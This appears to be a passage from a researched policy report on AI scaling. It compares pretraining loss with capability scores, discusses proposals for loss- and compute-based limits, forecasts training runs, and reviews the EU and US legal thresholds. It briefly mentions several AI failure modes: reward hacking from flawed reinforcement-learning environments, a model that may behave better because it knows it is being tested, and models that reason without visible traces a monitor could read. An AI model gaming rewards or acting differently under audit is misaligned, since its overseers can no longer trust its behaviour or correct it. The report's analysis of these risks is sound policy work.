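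Among these released Anthropic models, the rate of improvement at most about doubled from the first period to the last, a much smaller change than METR found at OpenAI, although 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as dropping steeply in 2026. Anthropic also had no flat stretch as long as OpenAI's. That fits gw's view that much of the bend in OpenAI's curve reflects OpenAI's own delay. The unreleased models suggest the opposite, but three months is a very short period, and a single good model could account for the difference.

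The same question has come up about Anthropic's capability scores. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores and suggests that they fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against an explanation based only on a jump. A jump and a steeper slope can both be present, as in dprkay's fit, and a single bent line will then exaggerate the change in slope.

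### Where loss and capability part

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, so it is a good test of the base model but a poor guide to the finished product when developers change their post-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's figures, but their AECI scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

The gap is larger at OpenAI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the AECI, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, but it scored 12 points lower on the AECI.

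Loss and capability can also move together at an uneven rate. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI score rose 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the score rose by about the same amount, 4.8 points, so nobody could have predicted the second pair of changes from the first.

Even without reinforcement learning, there is no reason to expect capability to rise in proportion to the fall in loss. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a model's loss to a person's reaction time, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise or fall in proportion to it. METR's sevenfold acceleration therefore measures how much faster models are improving at predicting code, which doesn't mean that they are becoming capable seven times as fast.

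Kaplan nevertheless considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute, because improved methods have driven so much of the recent progress. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's models, whose losses kept falling in 2026 although most of them used less than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's earlier models are evidence against it, because the best ECI score rose 16.5 points between GPT-4 and o1 while OpenAI's loss and the size of the largest run both stayed nearly flat.

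### Loss as a basis for limits

OpenAI published its figures as part of a proposal to control the pace of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to track progress on that process and use it to inform shared safety standards. Each lab could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

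机器之心 lists four advantages that Pachocki sees in loss:

- It sums up a wide range of abilities in one number.
- It doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do.
- It can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet.
- Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

Ajeya Cotra of METR called pretraining loss a natural metric for limits. Another METR employee, speaking personally, thought it was a much better basis for limits than compute, because efficiency gains appear to be a large part of the acceleration in AI research.

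A lower loss is an early sign that a model will be more capable, but it doesn't show which abilities the model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Without such predictions, it is hard to justify a limit of 0.70 over one of 0.65. O'Shei would prefer limits based on what models do in isolated test environments, including whether they stay within their access restrictions.

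Kaplan uses loss as a research tool at Anthropic but has three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. For example, a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. This is a strong argument against using loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's actual proposal, which includes other measurements. That proposal would, however, depend heavily on what those measurements are.

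The second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or switch to a kind of model that doesn't predict one token at a time. They could also let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. None of these changes would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Capability scores are harder to manipulate this way, because a developer would have to release a worse product or deliberately misreport its results, and an auditor is more likely to catch misreporting.

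Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring flaw in even one can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers intended. Kaplan gives the results of automated alignment audits for four models that went through post-training together as evidence that stronger pretraining is safer. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

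| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The pattern is consistent, but four models from one company aren't much evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may simply have behaved better during the audit.

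Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitoring models too. Better monitors could plausibly catch bad behaviour visible in a model's actions, but they are less reassuring for plans that a model never writes down.

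Lorica mentions a further problem that Anthropic raised. Labs could spend the time below a limit finding better ways to train, then apply all of that research at once when the limit rose. The result might look like gw's account of OpenAI in 2026, with a long flat stretch followed by a burst of improvement that monitoring would have to handle.

Anthropic proposes to keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: capability scores after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the labs would also test unreleased models. Capability scores reflect gains that loss misses, but a lab can't measure them until it has finished much of post-training. By then the lab may have a more capable model than the limit was meant to allow.

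## Applying the figures to forecasts and legal thresholds

Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how much compute it will take, but not what loss or capability score the model will reach. Forecasters therefore use training compute to predict future models, and lawmakers use it to decide which models to regulate.

### Extending the line from GPT-3

GPT-3, from May 2020, took 3.1×10^23 FLOP to train. If the largest run grew by a factor of g per year from then on, it would have reached 3.1×10^23 × g^6.3 FLOP by mid-September 2026, 6.3 years later.

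| Growth per year | Total growth | Expected largest run (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6,200-fold | 2×10^27 | 2 times as large |
| 5× | 25,000-fold | 8×10^27 | 8 times as large |
| 6× | 80,000-fold | 2.5×10^28 | 26 times as large |

These three rates are the bottom, middle and top of Epoch AI's range for frontier language models. The largest known run was slightly behind the schedule implied by the bottom rate and far behind the one implied by the middle rate.

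The disagreement comes from compounding. After t years, a line that rises fivefold a year is (5/4)^t times as high as one that rises fourfold. The gap is 25% after one year, much smaller than the error in most estimates of a single run, but it reaches a factor of two after 3.1 years, four after 6.2 and ten after a little over ten. The effect of an error in the slope keeps growing in this way, while a wrong estimate for GPT-3 would shift the whole line by a constant factor.

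A forecaster can limit the damage by starting from the latest record. The table shows when the largest run would reach 10^28 FLOP.

| Starting point | At 4× a year | At 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | November 2027 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | May 2028 | February 2028 |

Starting from GPT-3, the two rates give dates a year apart, and the earlier date has already passed without any known run coming close. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, the dates are only three months apart. But using that starting point means assuming that growth resumes at the old rate and never catches up to the earlier trend, which is a big assumption after a period without growth.

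### Forecasting the next record

A useful forecast of the next record gives ranges for both its date and its size, because the interval around a growth rate applies to the slope of the trend line, not to individual runs. The record has been broken six times since GPT-3, not counting Grok 4's near-tie with Grok 3. Each new record came 6 to 19 months after the last and used about 2 to 9 times as much compute.

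If the next wait comes from the same process as the last six, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the seven, so it has a 5 in 7 chance (about 70%) of falling between the shortest and longest so far. The same applies to the size of the step. These ranges give a date between March 2027 and April 2028, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release, and a size between 1.9×10^27 and 8.6×10^27 FLOP. If timing and size are independent, the chance that both ranges are right is about 50%.

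Information about hardware and companies' plans can improve these ranges. Colossus 2, with a projected 1.1 million H100 equivalents, could do about 4.6×10^27 FLOP in four months at 40% utilisation, and Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027. The top of the size range is therefore unlikely for most of the period. The bottom may be too high, since Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. That run won't finish soon. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary delay of at least six weeks to the company's next frontier pretraining run, to make time for security and alignment research.

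A reasonable forecast in December 2026 would be:

> The next model to use at least 1.5 times GPT-6 Astra's training compute will come out between March 2027 and April 2028, and will use between 1.5×10^27 and 5×10^27 FLOP.

The forecast has about an even chance of being entirely right. It uses release dates, and its requirement of at least half rules out a near-tie like Grok 4's. If no such model is released by the end of April 2028, the forecast was wrong, however large the next one is.

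Forecasters can also attach each date to a set of assumptions. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the first model above 10^28 FLOP would appear in 2027 if investment boomed, in 2028 if past trends continued, and in 2029 if spending levelled off. Readers can then see which assumption to revise when a date passes.

### The legal lines at 10^25 and 10^26

The EU's AI Act uses the lower threshold. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin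 on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The European Commission's guidelines, as Epoch AI describes them, also cover companies that modify someone else's model. The modified model counts as a distinct one if the changes took more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would be about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

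Two US federal rules set a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above the threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An export rule issued that month applied the threshold to the weights of closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Amodei was still appealing for a federal AI safety law in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

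California, New York and Illinois have gone further by enacting laws on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both use the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the National Law Review. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to post-training. The strictest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

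A single training run above 10^26 FLOP is enough to bring a company under SB 53, but the company must publish a transparency report before release only for models above that threshold. If Nesov is right that Claude Fable took about 3×10^26 FLOP, Anthropic is a frontier developer under the law. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would still not need a report, because they used less than 10^26 FLOP.

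### How many models the 10^26 line was expected to catch

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. It warned that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the compute threshold.

Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest training run by multiplying the cost of the biggest cluster by its computing speed per dollar and by the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be spread below that record much as they were from 2010 to 2024, with an adjustment for how many come within a factor of ten of it. Finally, it projected the total number of notable models and counted how many would exceed each threshold.

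| Scenario | Biggest cluster in 2030 | Notable models a year in 2030 | Of these, within a factor of ten of the record | Above 10^26 by start of 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6x a year. Epoch AI first assumed a $300 billion cluster for 2030, but lowered the figure because training all the projected models would have needed too much electricity.

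With less than a month to go, only about five models are estimated to be above the line, half the number in the conservative scenario and 25 fewer than the median. Over two years, that shortfall from the median is about 12 models a year. When Epoch AI tested its method on data up to 2022, its predictions for 2024 were off by an average of five models, so this would be an unusually large error.

Secrecy probably accounts for part of the gap, because Epoch AI projected only models whose compute someone can estimate. Another part could come from the number of models near the record, which most affected Epoch AI's short-term results. A tenth of GPT-6 Astra's compute is about 10^26 FLOP, so the models above the legal line are now almost the same as those within a factor of ten of the record. Historically, a typical year had only three models that close to the record.

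Epoch AI also left improvements in training methods out of the projection, because it had little evidence of how they affect investment. So none of its three scenarios describes a company that has the chips for much larger runs but builds leading models without doing such runs, as Anthropic appears to have done in 2026.

The projection is also not a forecast of how many models a law would cover, because it leaves out models that aren't notable, which become more common further below the record. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, of which only 156 were notable. The projection also counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, while a regulator might count each version separately.

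### When capable models stay below the line

Willison (2025) quotes a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who says Anthropic told him in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Most of the company's 2026 models still didn't exceed 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan now thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

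A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models below it as training methods improve. Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold just over three years ago. If compute efficiency has grown threefold a year since then, a model trained just below the threshold today is as good as one that would have taken 3×10^27 FLOP with 2023 methods. The equivalent is about 9×10^26 FLOP if efficiency has grown twofold a year, and more than 10^29 FLOP if it has grown tenfold.

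Regulators could move the threshold, but no single threshold can both keep the number of covered models manageable and keep covering the same level of capability. The first goal, which was Epoch AI's concern, would require raising the threshold as the frontier grows, while the second would require lowering it as methods improve.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* favours lowering the threshold. The June 2026 proposal would cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test is a sensible addition, because a company can do a lot of research even if its final training run is small. But the lower compute threshold alone would soon be too high. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 in about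 two years. The detailed version of the proposal, Anthropic (2026), accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that the law may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10^25 line could impose costs on smaller developers and give the richest labs an advantage. The revenue and spending tests address much of this concern by exempting any company below both amounts. Companies just above them would still bear costs that would be negligible for a company as large as Google.

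Defenders of compute thresholds usually describe them as a first filter that selects models for testing to find out which are dangerous. This answers the complaint that thresholds include harmless models, since testing can clear them, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of capable models below the threshold, which never reach the testing stage. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate smaller models. SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone, so covering smaller models would require a new definition.

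California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.14*, 2025). The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists three of the criteria. Developers should be able to tell early, ideally before training, whether the law covers them. The test should also be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result.

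Compute does well on the first two criteria and poorly on the third. For example, Epoch AI's likely range for Claude Opus 4 spans California's compute threshold. Capability scores have the opposite strengths. Outsiders can test a model once they have access to it, but nobody can know the score before training. It would make sense to combine the measures, using compute or spending to determine who must submit to testing and the test results to determine what they must do next.

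California may move in that direction anyway. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report recommended independent testing throughout training and deployment, baseline standards for all AI companies, and state power to order emergency shutdowns. These recommendations are not yet law.

The same problem is harder for international agreements, because a country might hide a training run. backslashN worries that Anthropic's disclosure undermines plans to verify a slowdown by monitoring large clusters. One such plan would make research on better methods public, assuming inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use it. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities require. If the original Fable took 3×10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as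 efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

About 25,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do 10^26 FLOP in four months, and a cluster of that size could be hard for inspectors to find. The world's largest cluster was already about that size at the end of 2023. Another threefold gain would cut the number of chips needed to around 8,000.

### A checklist for claims about compute

The table applies six questions to claims of the kind that appear in articles and policy debates.

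| Question | Typical claim | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count? | "There will be 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027." | Epoch AI's projection covers only notable models with compute estimates. A law may cover others. |
| Which dates does it use? | "The record grew fivefold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3." | This is the rate by release date. By training date it is about 3.6x. |
| Where does the period start and end? | "Since Grok 3, growth has slowed to 1.6x a year." | The period starts just after one jump and ends just after another. Moving both ends back by a day gives 4.5x. |
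| Does it include post-training? | "Most 2026 Claude models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute." | Anthropic's limit includes post-training, but Epoch AI's main figures usually don't, so the true gap may be larger. |
| How good are the estimates? | "Claude Opus 4 was above California's line." | The central estimate is 1.5×10^26 FLOP, but it is speculative and the likely range includes values below the line. |
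| Does it move from compute to capability? | "A 10^25 line is 100 times below the leading models." | Sacks's comparison fits the largest run. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than ten times the proposed line. |
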